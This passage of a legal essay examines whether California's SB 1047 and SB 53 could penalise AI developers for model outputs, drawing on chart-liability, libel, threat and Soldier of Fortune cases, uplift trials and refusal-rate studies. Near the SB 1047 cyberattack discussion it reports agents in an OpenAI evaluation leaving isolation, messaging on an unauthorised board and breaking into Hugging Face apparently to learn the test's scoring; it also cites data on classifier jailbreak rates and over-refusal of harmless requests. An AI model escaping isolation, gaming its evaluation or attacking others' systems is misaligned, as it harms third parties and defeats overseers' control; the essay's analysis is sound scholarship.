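*Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from the 1964 crash of a Bonanza Airlines plane on its approach to Las Vegas, which killed everyone aboard. The crew had used a Jeppesen chart that showed the approach from above and from the side. The two drawings appeared to have the same scale, but one covered fifteen miles and the other three. Every word and figure on the chart was correct. The Ninth Circuit still upheld a finding that the chart was a defective product, because its purpose was to turn the data into a picture that a pilot could understand at a glance, and that picture was misleading.

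*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) went further. A cargo plane had hit a mountain in Alaska while its crew followed a Jeppesen chart that accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure. Jeppesen argued that the government's information was at fault, not the chart. The Ninth Circuit held the company liable because it had turned the procedure into a chart and sold it. A California state appeals court also treated a chart as a product in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen* (1985).

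These decisions help defenders of SB 1047 in two ways. First, the passengers on the Las Vegas flight had never read the chart, so, like the victims of an AI-enabled weapon, they had no chance to judge the information for themselves. Second, the courts applied strict liability, which holds even careful companies liable, while SB 1047 required only reasonable care. Defenders can argue that if a company can be liable without fault for a misleading chart, it should also be liable for carelessness with a model. But none of the three courts decided whether the First Amendment allowed such liability.

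The Ninth Circuit distinguished these cases in *Winter*, when it refused to treat the mushroom encyclopedia as a product. It called charts "highly technical tools" and compared them to a compass, since people use both to find their way. It said the encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use a compass, which it regarded as pure thought and expression. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

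Both sides can use this distinction. A general model is software, and if its developer designed it to refuse weapons questions, a version that answers them has failed to work as intended. Models also give people practical, step-by-step help, as a compass or a chart does. But the encyclopedia was practical too, and that did not make it a product. A model that explains how to culture a pathogen does much the same thing as a book about laboratory technique. The comparison with a chart is strongest when a model controls equipment or carries out a cyberattack, but defenders hardly need the comparison in those cases.

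### When the defect is what the answer says

Objectors can therefore accept that a model is a product and still say that its alleged defect is its content. Unlike a heater that catches fire, a model that explains a nerve agent is dangerous only because of the information in its explanation. The judge in the *13 Reasons Why* case rejected the challenge to Netflix's algorithm for the same reason. Objectors can also argue that lawyers could otherwise turn almost any rule against speech into a product-safety rule by calling a book's ideas a design defect.

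Defenders reply that a developer can test for a mass-casualty capability without regard to anyone's opinions. Testers can ask a model to help with the difficult steps in making a weapon and have experts grade the answers for accuracy and completeness. The user's beliefs or motives would not affect the grade. Nor would the model's praise or condemnation of biological warfare, because a speech in favour of an attack gives an attacker no technical help.

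The reply addresses the worst suspicion, that a state might use safety rules to punish views it dislikes, but it doesn't make such a rule content-neutral. The Court in *Reed* said that a law aimed at a particular subject is content-based even if it treats every opinion on that subject equally, and instructions for making weapons are a subject. If defenders show only that the rule doesn't discriminate by viewpoint, it would still face strict scrutiny.

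The negligence argument is stronger when it separates the developer's breach of duty from the harm that followed. Suppose a company promised in its safety protocol to run biological tests, then skipped them to meet a launch date. The Attorney General could prove that breach from emails and test records without showing a judge any of the model's answers. Much of SB 1047 imposed duties of this kind, including those on cybersecurity, audits and record-keeping, and a court would probably have reviewed them under a lenient test.

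But to collect a penalty for deaths, the state would have had to show that the breach led to them. If the killer had worked from the model's explanation, that explanation would have been the central evidence. A court could then say, as the Supreme Court did in *Holder*, that a rule about conduct was operating as a rule about speech. The judge could still use negligence law to decide what care the company should have taken, but not to decide whether the Constitution allows a penalty for an accurate answer.

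Even then, the state might have won. Salib noted that a fair number of laws survive strict scrutiny and thought a rule confined to the most dangerous outputs, such as instructions for the nerve agent VX, might be one of them. He thought a rule that also covered tear gas and rat poison was much less likely to survive.

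## Which assistance the critical-harm definition reached

SB 1047 treated information as one way a model could help an attacker, and then excluded some of that information. The text therefore doesn't support the simplest answer its defenders could give to the speech objection, which is that the bill penalised help with an attack and left information alone.

### Information as a form of help

The public-information exclusion is the clearest evidence that the definition covered harms enabled by information. It excluded only some of the harms "caused or materially enabled by information". If information could never materially enable a critical harm, the exclusion would have had no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that leave a clause without effect. The cyberattack item supports the same conclusion, since it covered attacks for which a model only provided "precise instructions".

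The weapons item probably covered any material contribution, including instructions, whether or not it was precise. On that reading, the bill gave developers more room for loose advice about hacking than about pathogens. Someone could argue that legislators meant to leave weapons instructions out, because they wrote "instructions" in the cyberattack item but not in the weapons item. But then the bill would have covered written directions for disabling a power grid and not for spreading a plague, which would be a strange result.

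Even the item on autonomous conduct could have reached some speech, because it also covered "the solicitation or aiding and abetting" of a crime, and people usually solicit crimes by talking. It might therefore have covered a model that was working almost unsupervised and persuaded an engineer to sabotage a dam. The Attorney General might also have tried to apply this item to ordinary chatbot answers, since nobody supervises each one. A court would probably have refused, because that reading would have left the limit to "precise instructions" in the cyberattack item with very little effect.

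### What an ordinary person can get

In August 2024, legislators narrowed the exclusion by adding "reasonably" and "by an ordinary person", which increased the amount of information a developer could be liable for.

While the bill was before the legislature, critics and defenders of the clause argued about these words online. One critic complained that people kept describing the bill as exempting all public information, which it didn't. In negligence cases, he wrote, the law seems to assume that ordinary people know very little, so a court might decide that much of what specialists consider basic was out of their reach. He imagined a gifted biology teacher who posts videos online. Students love them, and some go on to found companies, but one viewer uses what he learned to make a weapon and kills people. Nobody would hold the teacher liable, he argued, but a developer whose model gave the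 same explanations to the same people might be. He saw no reason for the law to honour one way of spreading knowledge and penalise the other.

A defender replied that the test in the clause was what an ordinary person could obtain, not what he already knew. By 2024 an ordinary person could obtain a great deal, because models too small for the bill to cover could already find and explain most published science. He concluded that a covered model would almost have to do original intellectual work before its developer risked liability. He also thought the teacher was the wrong comparison, because a model teaches people privately. If the teacher had written out the steps for one student to make a weapon and then helped that student plan its release, the police would treat the teacher as a suspect.

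The defender was right that "accessible" refers to getting information, not knowing it. But the critic was right that the definition covered some published information. A paper on the internet can still be out of an ordinary person's reach because it is in Russian, costs money, or is one of several hundred they would have to know to look for. The word "reasonably" lets a court consider how much effort the search would take. The defender's point about smaller models holds only if those models can find and explain the information and don't refuse to.

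The ordinary-person test also took no account of the attacker's own expertise. Suppose a trained microbiologist asks a model for something he could have found in the specialist literature in an afternoon. An ordinary person couldn't have found it, so the exclusion doesn't apply, even though this user hardly needed the model. The developer would have to argue that the model had not "materially" enabled the harm. Another supporter of the bill relied on that word to answer the worry about jargon. He thought a model that only translated technical language would not meet that standard if the attacker could cheaply have hired an unscrupulous expert to do the same.

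The bill didn't settle who had to prove that information was available elsewhere, or as of what date. If the relevant date was that of the trial, a developer could have avoided liability because someone else published the information later. In practice, the developer would have looked for a public source for each important sentence in the model's answers, to argue that the information was publicly available. OpenAI has since made that argument in court about its chatbot. The state would have had the harder job of proving that no such source existed.

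### New and expert knowledge

The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described the exclusion as leaving only "marginal risks", not bioweapon recipes that anyone could find with a search engine. This was meant to reassure developers, but an objector can use the same description against the bill. The bill penalised only answers that add something to what people could find anyway, and new and expert knowledge is usually the most valuable part of scientific speech.

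*United States v. The Progressive*, the 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, raised a similar question. The article's author, Howard Morland, was a journalist who had worked largely from public sources, and the magazine argued that any "diligent seeker" could find the same material. The federal judge found that the article contained concepts that were vital to the bomb and weren't public. He doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from it, since that takes a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He blocked publication for these reasons.

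The decision is weak authority, as explained above, but it shows how hard it is to separate public information from new information. Morland's facts were mostly public, and the government was worried partly because he had put them together. Models constantly combine public facts in this way. SB 1047 didn't make clear whether a protocol that a model had assembled from twenty published papers counted as public, because each step was available, or as new, because nobody had written down the whole protocol.

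The objectors' reply describes fairly what the bill covered, but it has a weakness as a constitutional argument, because the exclusion for information available elsewhere also made the bill easier to defend as narrowly tailored. Information that is hard to get elsewhere is both more valuable to honest users and more dangerous in an attacker's hands, and it's difficult to see how any law against AI-assisted weapons could restrict attackers' access to it without also affecting honest users.

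### Four cases

In an example Dean Ball gave in Hyperdimensional, a hacker gets a model to write a phishing email asking a water plant's staff to reset their passwords. The model contributes only words, but the bill's final text would probably not have covered them. The model didn't conduct the attack, and a polite email to employees isn't a set of "precise instructions" for conducting one. That leaves the item on "other grave harms", and courts are reluctant to use such a general item to cover what a specific one leaves out.

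In a comment on Hyperdimensional, a reader told Ball that the June version no longer covered the example, because a person can correct the wording of an email without a covered model. The reader's conclusion was probably right, but the reason doesn't quite fit the text. The exclusion depended on whether the *information* was available elsewhere, and the hacker needed a piece of writing, not information. Ball agreed that legislators had improved the bill a great deal. He remained a critic because he considered its safety standards unclear and its liability unpredictable, and because he distrusted the new state agency that the bill still included then.

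Suppose a user asks which bacterium causes a disease and how it spreads, and the model gives the answer found in any introductory textbook. Again the claim would rest entirely on words. The weapons item has no minimum level of detail, so in principle a fact like this could be part of what enabled an attack, but the public-information exclusion covers it. An advanced textbook makes the case harder, because an ordinary person could buy the book without understanding it. The Attorney General could argue that the model had made the information accessible for the first time. I think a court would have rejected this, since the book is for sale and the clause refers to access, but the act told courts to construe it liberally, which would have supported the state's argument.

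The third user is trying to make a weapon and is stuck. He describes what he did and what went wrong, and the model identifies the mistake and tells him how to fix it. The weapons item applies. The exclusion probably doesn't, because nobody has published an answer to his particular problem, although the developer would reply that the underlying principles are in the literature. The claim still rests entirely on words, but the model is now doing a consultant's work. A commenter on *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, a post about an early draft, compared a model without safeguards to an employment agency that advertises clever staff who will follow any instruction, even to help with crimes. The comparison fits this case well, but it fits the textbook fact much less. The weapons item was best suited to troubleshooting, and troubleshooting also makes the First Amendment question unavoidable.

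In the last case, the model itself breaks into a utility's computers. The cyberattack item expressly covers this. If the model acted with little human oversight, the item on autonomous conduct could cover it too. The public-information exclusion does not apply, because the harm comes from the model's actions, not from information it gave a person.

In 2024 critics could dismiss this last case as hypothetical. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, covers the attack. The same month METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. It found that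 about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack's main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring system worked.

SB 1047 would not have treated this episode as a critical harm. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, and $500 million of damage seems very unlikely. But if the model was large enough for the bill to cover, OpenAI would probably have had to report the episode as a safety incident. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a covered model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

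It is less clear whether OpenAI would have breached a duty. According to AGORA's copy of the bill, the duties attached to a model's release did not apply while a developer used the model only for training or "reasonable evaluation", and these agents were in an evaluation. The Attorney General could have argued that an evaluation is not reasonable if the agents can reach another company's servers. He could also have relied on the duty to take reasonable care over "other appropriate measures" before training began. The agents' 70,000 messages would have been evidence in such a case, and would not have involved anyone's freedom of speech.

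### How much help models give

Whether the state could prove that a model had materially enabled an attack depends partly on how much models help attackers. For biology, the best public evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

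The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

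Other results favoured the group with AI, which did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the group without AI, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Across all the tasks, the researchers tracked 22 steps, and more of the AI group reached 21 of them than of the other group. Combining the results after the trial had ended, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

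The trial was too small to settle whether models help. The researchers had expected about 19% of the group without AI and 40% of the group with it to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The 5.2% and 6.6% completion rates therefore don't prove that models give no help. The result suggests that a lack of hands-on skill is a serious obstacle. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials.

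Ball had made a similar prediction to another reader of Hyperdimensional, who worried that a model would soon give anyone a workable plan for making anthrax. He replied that the knowledge was only a small part of the task, and that someone who could buy all the equipment probably wouldn't need the model. The trial gives his view some support, at least for novices using 2025 models. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which removed some of the practical obstacles he had in mind. They also warned against using the results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

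Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models, so the newer evidence comes from the developers' own assessments. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, from June 2026, states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This doesn't contradict the findings of Hong and colleagues, because they studied beginners and Anthropic's assessment concerns skilled attackers with money. Anthropic was also judging its own product, without a control group.

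### Proving that a model made the difference

A controlled trial measures the average effect on a group, but a court has to decide whether a model enabled one particular attack. American courts have faced this problem with drugs. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held that families relying on statistics had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. If the increase was smaller, a given child's injury would probably have happened anyway.

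The same arithmetic works for uplift. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, then of every 140 people who succeed with a model, about 100 would have succeeded without it. The model made the difference for the other 40, or about 29%, well short of "more likely than not". At the top of the estimated range, it would have made the difference for about 62%. These figures assume that attackers are like the volunteers in the trial, but real attackers may be much more determined. They also assume that a court would require but-for causation, which the bill did not clearly require. Still, one supporter who had discussed the phrase with a law professor guessed that a model that halved the cost of making a weapon would probably not have materially enabled it, and that one that cut the cost a hundredfold probably would have. An average effect of 1.4 is below even the twofold effect he thought probably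 insufficient.

In a real case, the attacker's own history would matter much more than any average. If he had failed for months, then asked a model what he was doing wrong and succeeded the next week, the conversation would be powerful evidence. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may have a record of the conversation. If the developer published the weights, there may be no record unless the police find one on the attacker's computer.

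Even a small average uplift could have mattered before any attack, because reasonable care depends on how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is. A model that raised every would-be attacker's chance of success by 40% would raise the expected number of successful attacks by the same proportion, and each one might kill thousands. A court could have found it careless to release such a model without safeguards, but been unable to conclude that the model had caused a particular attack.

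The trial's design is close to the comparison that the public-information exclusion called for, since the group without AI consisted of fairly ordinary people using public sources. But SB 1047 ruled out only *covered* models as public sources, so a fair test under the bill would have let the comparison group use smaller and older models too. That would probably have reduced the measured uplift of a new model.

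### The wording of SB 53

In September 2025, a year after the veto, California enacted SB 53, a second bill by Wiener. Its text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" instead of "critical harm" and changes several of the disputed phrases.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a weapon | Any help that "caused or materially enabled" the harm | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing the weapon |
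| Cyberattacks | A model that conducts an attack or gives "precise instructions" for one | A model that conducts an attack with no meaningful human oversight |
| Public information left out | What an ordinary person could reasonably get | What is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" |
| Sources that count as public | Anything except a covered model | Anything except a foundation model |
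| Size of the harm | Mass casualties, or in some categories $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident |

SB 53's cyberattack wording drops the most explicit reference to speech in SB 1047. A model that only explains how to attack a power grid is not conducting an attack, so it falls outside SB 53's definition, as does Ball's phishing email. For weapons, SB 53 requires "expert-level" assistance, a minimum that SB 1047 lacked. A fact from an introductory textbook would not meet that standard, even without an exclusion for public information.

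The new exclusion is broader than the old one in one respect and narrower in two. It is broader because it doesn't mention an ordinary person, so an article in a specialist journal counts as public even if few people could find or follow it. This answers the critic's main complaint about SB 1047. It is narrower, first, because the information must be available in a similar form. A protocol that a model has pieced together from twenty papers probably isn't, and the information in an article like Morland's might not be either. Second, the source can't be a foundation model, which means any general-purpose model trained on broad data, whatever its size. A developer therefore can't rely on the fact that an older chatbot would have given the same answer. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which blocked all AI tools for one group, fits this comparison better than it fits SB 1047's.

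According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that September, legislators added the public-information exemption, along with many other changes, to answer the bill's opponents. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. More importantly, the two bills use the definition for different purposes. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. It doesn't require reasonable care or make a developer pay damages when its model helps an attacker. A vague definition therefore means some extra paperwork for a developer under SB 53, whereas under SB 1047 it could have led to damages for an answer that a model gave to a stranger.

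Even so, the legislature did not manage to exclude speech from its description of dangerous help with weapons. Under SB 53, a model that helps someone correct a failed experiment gives expert-level assistance, and that assistance consists entirely of information.

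## How much fault the First Amendment requires, and what developers would withhold

Whether a state may penalise a developer for what its model told an attacker also depends on how much the developer was at fault. Suppose a model helps an attacker make a toxin. Under strict liability, the developer is liable however careful it was. Under negligence, the standard that SB 1047 called reasonable care, it is liable if a reasonable company would have prevented the help. Under recklessness, it is liable only if people at the company knew of a substantial risk and released the model anyway. Under an intent standard, it is liable only if they wanted to help the attacker.

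The less fault a law requires, the more lawful speech it discourages. Someone who means no harm has little to fear from a law that punishes only intentional harm. Under a negligence rule, the same person has to worry that a jury will later call an honest judgment careless, and the easiest protection is to avoid saying anything close to the legal limit.

An AI developer has a particular reason to avoid answers that might lead to liability, because it earns so little from any one answer. Suppose it earns one cent for each answer to a certain kind of question about bacteria, and each answer has a one in 100 million chance of contributing to a $500 million disaster. The expected harm is $5 per answer. If courts would find the developer careless after one such disaster in ten, its expected liability is 50 cents per answer, and it will refuse the question. If it were liable only for recklessness,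 and courts would find it reckless after one such disaster in a thousand, its expected liability would be half a cent, and it would answer.

These numbers are invented, and they don't show that the recklessness rule is better. If the answer is worth $20 to an honest researcher, refusing it causes a loss that the developer doesn't bear. If the answer is worth $1, the developer should refuse, and only the negligence rule makes it do so.

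### Booksellers, libel and threats

The Supreme Court ruled out strict liability for booksellers in *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookshop, even if the bookseller did not know what was in it. Eleazar Smith was sentenced to 30 days in jail. Justice William Brennan reasoned that booksellers under such a rule would stock only what they had read, so the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. He accepted that a state may hold food sellers strictly liable for what they sell, but said freedom of speech prevents the same rule for books. The Court declined to say what mental state would be enough for liability.

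*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) allowed a negligence standard in some libel cases. Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who had represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. A magazine of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, falsely called him a "Communist-fronter" and accused him of helping to frame the officer. The Court held that when the plaintiff is a private person, a state may choose its own standard of fault, as long as it requires some fault. Many states chose negligence.

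Defenders of SB 1047 can fairly cite *Gertz* to show that the First Amendment allows liability for negligent speech. But the Court reasoned that false statements of fact have no constitutional value and that it protects some of them only to leave room for true speech, whereas a correct laboratory protocol does have value. *Gertz* also limited plaintiffs who proved only negligence to compensation for actual injury. To collect punitive damages, they had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

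That limit matters for SB 1047 because its civil penalties depended on a model's training cost, not on anyone's losses. A court that followed *Gertz* might therefore accept damages for a careless release but reject the penalty. California could reply that the Court in *Gertz* was worried about juries with unlimited discretion, while the bill capped its penalties.

*Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989) is a closer precedent for true information. A Florida newspaper printed a rape victim's name that a reporter had copied from a police report, and a jury awarded her $100,000 under a statute that forbade publishing such names. The Supreme Court reversed, partly because the trial judge had treated any publication as automatically negligent, which gave true statements less protection than defamatory lies about private people. SB 1047 didn't have this flaw, since the state would have had to prove carelessness.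 The Court also left room for liability where a state has an interest of the highest order, and preventing mass death must be one. But after *Florida Star* it's hard to argue that the fault required for true information can be lower than in *Gertz*.

The Supreme Court's most recent decision on mental state is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages, opening new accounts when she blocked him, and some of them frightened her badly enough that she cancelled performances. Colorado convicted him after showing only that a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the state also had to show that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence.

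Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rests on the chilling effect. She accepted that true threats have no First Amendment protection and do the same harm whatever the speaker was thinking. She still required recklessness, because people may keep quiet if they are unsure how others will take their words, or if they fear that a court will get it wrong or that defending themselves will be expensive. She chose recklessness as a compromise, since requiring knowledge or intent would let too many real threats go unpunished.

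Objectors can apply all of this to a developer. *Counterman* was a criminal case, but Kagan borrowed its standard from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a civil case, so the difference doesn't defeat their argument. Defenders have a better answer in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's dissent. She pointed out that the Court accepts an objective test in other areas, including libel suits by private people, and *Counterman* didn't change the test in those areas. Neither *Gertz* nor *Counterman* concerned information that helps somebody else commit a crime.

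### Two murders and one magazine

Two federal appeals courts have considered that situation under negligence law, both in cases against *Soldier of Fortune*, a magazine for mercenaries and military enthusiasts that ran classified ads from people offering their services. The magazine won one case and lost the other.

In 1984 the magazine ran an advertisement in which John Wayne Hearn and a partner described themselves as former Marines and weapons specialists available for "high risk assignments". Robert Black, a Texan, contacted Hearn and paid him $10,000 to kill his wife, Sandra. Sandra's son and her mother, Marjorie Eimann, sued the magazine, and a jury awarded them $9.4 million.

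The Fifth Circuit threw out the verdict in *Eimann v. Soldier of Fortune* (1989) under the usual Texas negligence test, which weighs the likelihood and gravity of a harm against the burden of preventing it. The harm was as grave as possible, but the magazine had run about 2,000 such advertisements over a decade, and the plaintiffs could connect at most nine of them to crimes. Because Hearn's wording was ambiguous, the magazine would have had to reject every advertisement that might conceivably hide something sinister to be safe, and the judges thought that was too much to ask of a publisher.

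The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled against the magazine in *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992). Michael Savage's advertisement began "GUN FOR HIRE", called him a professional mercenary who was discreet and "very private", and said he would consider all jobs. A businessman hired him to have his partner, Richard Braun, killed. In 1985 a gunman shot Braun dead outside his home near Atlanta and wounded his 16-year-old son. Braun's sons won a verdict of more than $12 million, which the trial judge cut to about $4.4 million.

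The Eleventh Circuit upheld the reduced award, but only after finding that the trial judge had told the jury to apply a narrowed kind of negligence. The jury could find the magazine liable only if the advertisement "on its face" would have alerted a reasonable publisher to a clearly identifiable, unreasonable risk of violent crime. The magazine had no duty to investigate its advertisers. The judges reasoned that a publisher could recognise an offer of criminal services as easily as its readers evidently had, so the rule would not make magazines reject ordinary advertisements. One of the three judges dissented, finding even this wording ambiguous. Tone calls the decision controversial among First Amendment advocates.

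The outcomes differed mostly because the advertisements were worded differently. Both courts rejected a duty to investigate ambiguous advertisements. Neither decision binds courts in California, and both concerned advertising, which gets less First Amendment protection than most other speech.

The figure of nine in 2,000 resembles an argument Volokh still makes. He told Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) that authors should be able to work without fearing a jury verdict over harmful behaviour by "a tiny fraction of the audience". His example was *Romeo and Juliet*, which romanticises teenage suicide. This is a strong argument for protecting plays, but it is weaker for information about pathogens, because a model that helps one user in a hundred million may still do enormous damage. Volokh has proposed less protection for information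 that can help someone carry out a nuclear or biological attack.

### Reasonable care against these rules

SB 1047 would have satisfied *Smith*, because a developer that took reasonable care would not have been liable even if its model contributed to thousands of deaths. Among the other decisions, *Braun* probably fits best. The court imposed civil liability without proof of intent for words that led one person to kill another, and it took the risk to lawful speech seriously.

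Under *Braun*, the state could win only if something had alerted the company to the danger. If a company's testers recorded that a model gave them a working protocol for a nerve agent, and the company released the model unchanged, the danger would be as plain from those records as it was from "GUN FOR HIRE". If the testers instead worked honestly for months and found nothing, and an attacker later discovered a trick they had missed, *Braun* would protect the company. Under ordinary negligence, a jury could still decide that a reasonable laboratory would have found the trick.

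The *Braun* rule works badly when a developer never tested its model. A magazine has no duty to investigate its advertisers, and if a developer likewise had no duty to investigate its model, ignorance would be its best defence. SB 1047 would have closed that gap by requiring tests, a duty that raises little First Amendment difficulty. The recklessness standard in *Counterman* also works better here, because managers who cancel a test for catastrophic risk usually know they are ignoring that risk.

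"Reasonable care" is a flexible enough phrase that a court could have narrowed the bill without rewriting it. A judge could have told a jury, as the trial judge did in *Braun*, that a developer is negligent over its model's answers only if it had clear warning of the danger. Most likely, ordinary negligence would have been enough for stolen weights, skipped audits and autonomous attacks, damages for a model's answers would have required a standard like the one in *Braun*, and fines for those answers would have required recklessness. These predictions are uncertain, especially the last.

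### What the filters already block

Developers block questions about weapons even without a law like SB 1047. Since 2025 the main tool has been the classifier, a separate program that scans a user's questions and a model's answers and stops the exchange if it seems dangerous.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports tests of one such system, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. Across 10,000 computer-written attempts to trick the model, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. An earlier version had refused far more harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that a newer system refused 0.05% of real traffic.

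These averages cover everyone, including people asking for recipes and help with homework, so a scientist may be refused much more often than average. Suppose one conversation in a hundred is about biology and all the extra refusals fall there. Then an extra refusal rate of 0.38% overall would be 38% in biology conversations, and 0.05% would be 5%. The true biology rates are probably lower, since some refusals will fall elsewhere. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic said its classifiers sometimes flagged normal content, though a tenth as often as at first, and invited customers in cybersecurity and biological research to ask for exemptions.

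Tests that use only sensitive questions find much higher rates. Scale AI's *FORTRESS* (2025) paired 500 dangerous prompts, on subjects such as chemical weapons and terrorism, with harmless versions of the same requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 out of 100 for risky answers and 21.8 for wrongly refusing harmless requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 for risky answers and 1.4 for wrongful refusals. Both models are now old, but the scores still show how differently two large companies chose to treat the same questions when no statute dictated their approach.

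*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested models on requests from a cybersecurity competition in which students defend computer networks. The models refused requests containing alarming security terms nearly three times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. Telling the models that the user had permission made refusals more likely. Defenders and attackers often need the same information about a vulnerability, so a filter based on vocabulary will block many defenders.

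These figures show what companies withhold voluntarily, not the effect of a legal duty. The chilling effect of SB 1047 would have been whatever they withheld beyond that. Existing law influences even the voluntary baseline, since developers already face possible negligence suits. Refusal rates also leave out the most drastic withholding, which is never releasing a model or never publishing its weights.

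The figures show that some of the burden of blocking dangerous answers falls on honest users, and that this burden has shrunk as filters have improved. A negligence rule can account for this progress, because a precaution that was too crude to demand in 2024 may be reasonable in 2026. But the First Amendment treats voluntary blocking very differently from blocking that the state compels. A company that decides for itself what its model will discuss violates nobody's constitutional rights. In *Smith*, the Court objected to self-censorship that the state had compelled.

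### How a legal duty might have changed the filters

Several features of SB 1047 would have limited the pressure on developers to block more answers. The bill capped fines, though not damages. Its main duties covered only catastrophic harms, so it gave developers no reason to stop answering the everyday questions that Tone expects to disappear first under broad liability, such as which chemicals to use on a bathroom. A developer could also defend itself by showing that its protocol was as good as its competitors', and since all the leading companies already blocked weapons questions, matching them might have required little change.

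That comparison could also have pushed every developer to be as cautious as the strictest one. A company that refused fewer questions than its rivals would have risked a finding that its protocol was, in the words of AGORA's copy of the bill, "inferior". If each company tightened its filters to match the strictest, the standard itself would have become stricter. None of the four listed factors favoured developers for answering legitimate questions. The factors were not conclusive, so a court could still have considered the value of the legitimate answers that users would have lost, but developers could not have counted on that.

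Developers can't read answers in advance, so they have to rely on filters that also stop lawful answers. The Sixth Circuit met the same difficulty in *Watters v. TSR*, one of the cases Tone discusses, in which a mother blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide. The court observed that the only practicable way to keep the game from every "mentally fragile" person would be not to sell it. An AI developer has more options. It can refuse some questions and answer others, verify that a user works at a laboratory, or watch for suspicious patterns across conversations. A company that publishes its model's weights can do almost none of this, so the chilling effect would probably have been strongest for such a company.

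The best real-world evidence of how liability affects an online service comes from FOSTA, a law Congress passed in March 2018 that exposed websites to prosecution and lawsuits for facilitating prostitution. Within days, before the law had taken effect, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its entire personals section, explaining that it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services. It did so even though the new federal crime required *intent* to promote or facilitate prostitution, which Craigslist surely lacked.

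Craigslist's removal of its personals supports the objectors' prediction that a company will drop a whole subject when liability is large and revenue small. But it also weakens their claim that requiring a higher mental state solves the problem, since the fear of being sued was enough to make Craigslist drop the service. The personals were minor and free, whereas science and programming are among the main reasons people pay for AI models. A developer that refused everything about biology would lose customers to a competitor, and that risk would have partly offset the fear of liability.

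Some critics expected official guidance, rather than lawsuits, to chill speech. One predicted in an online debate that the bill's new state board would publish "best practices" on topics such as misinformation and deceptive images, and that companies would censor their models to comply. Another participant replied that non-binding guidance is very different from a judge holding a company liable.

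The bill's text partly supports the critic. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks of critical harms, which developers would have had to consider. Misinformation would normally have fallen outside that subject, although the category of "other grave harms" left some room for argument. Guidance can violate the First Amendment even if it isn't binding. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent distributors lists of objectionable books, because the distributors treated its notices as orders. A board that issued guidance only on weapons testing would have faced little risk under that decision.

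### Bills that set the bar elsewhere

Since the veto, legislators have proposed rules with both more and less demanding standards of fault than SB 1047's.

| Bill | Fault or breach required | Harms covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Failure to take reasonable care | Critical harms | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| Federal AI LEAD Act | Failure to take reasonable care, or none if the product is defective | Almost any injury, including emotional distress | Introduced September 2025, sent to committee |
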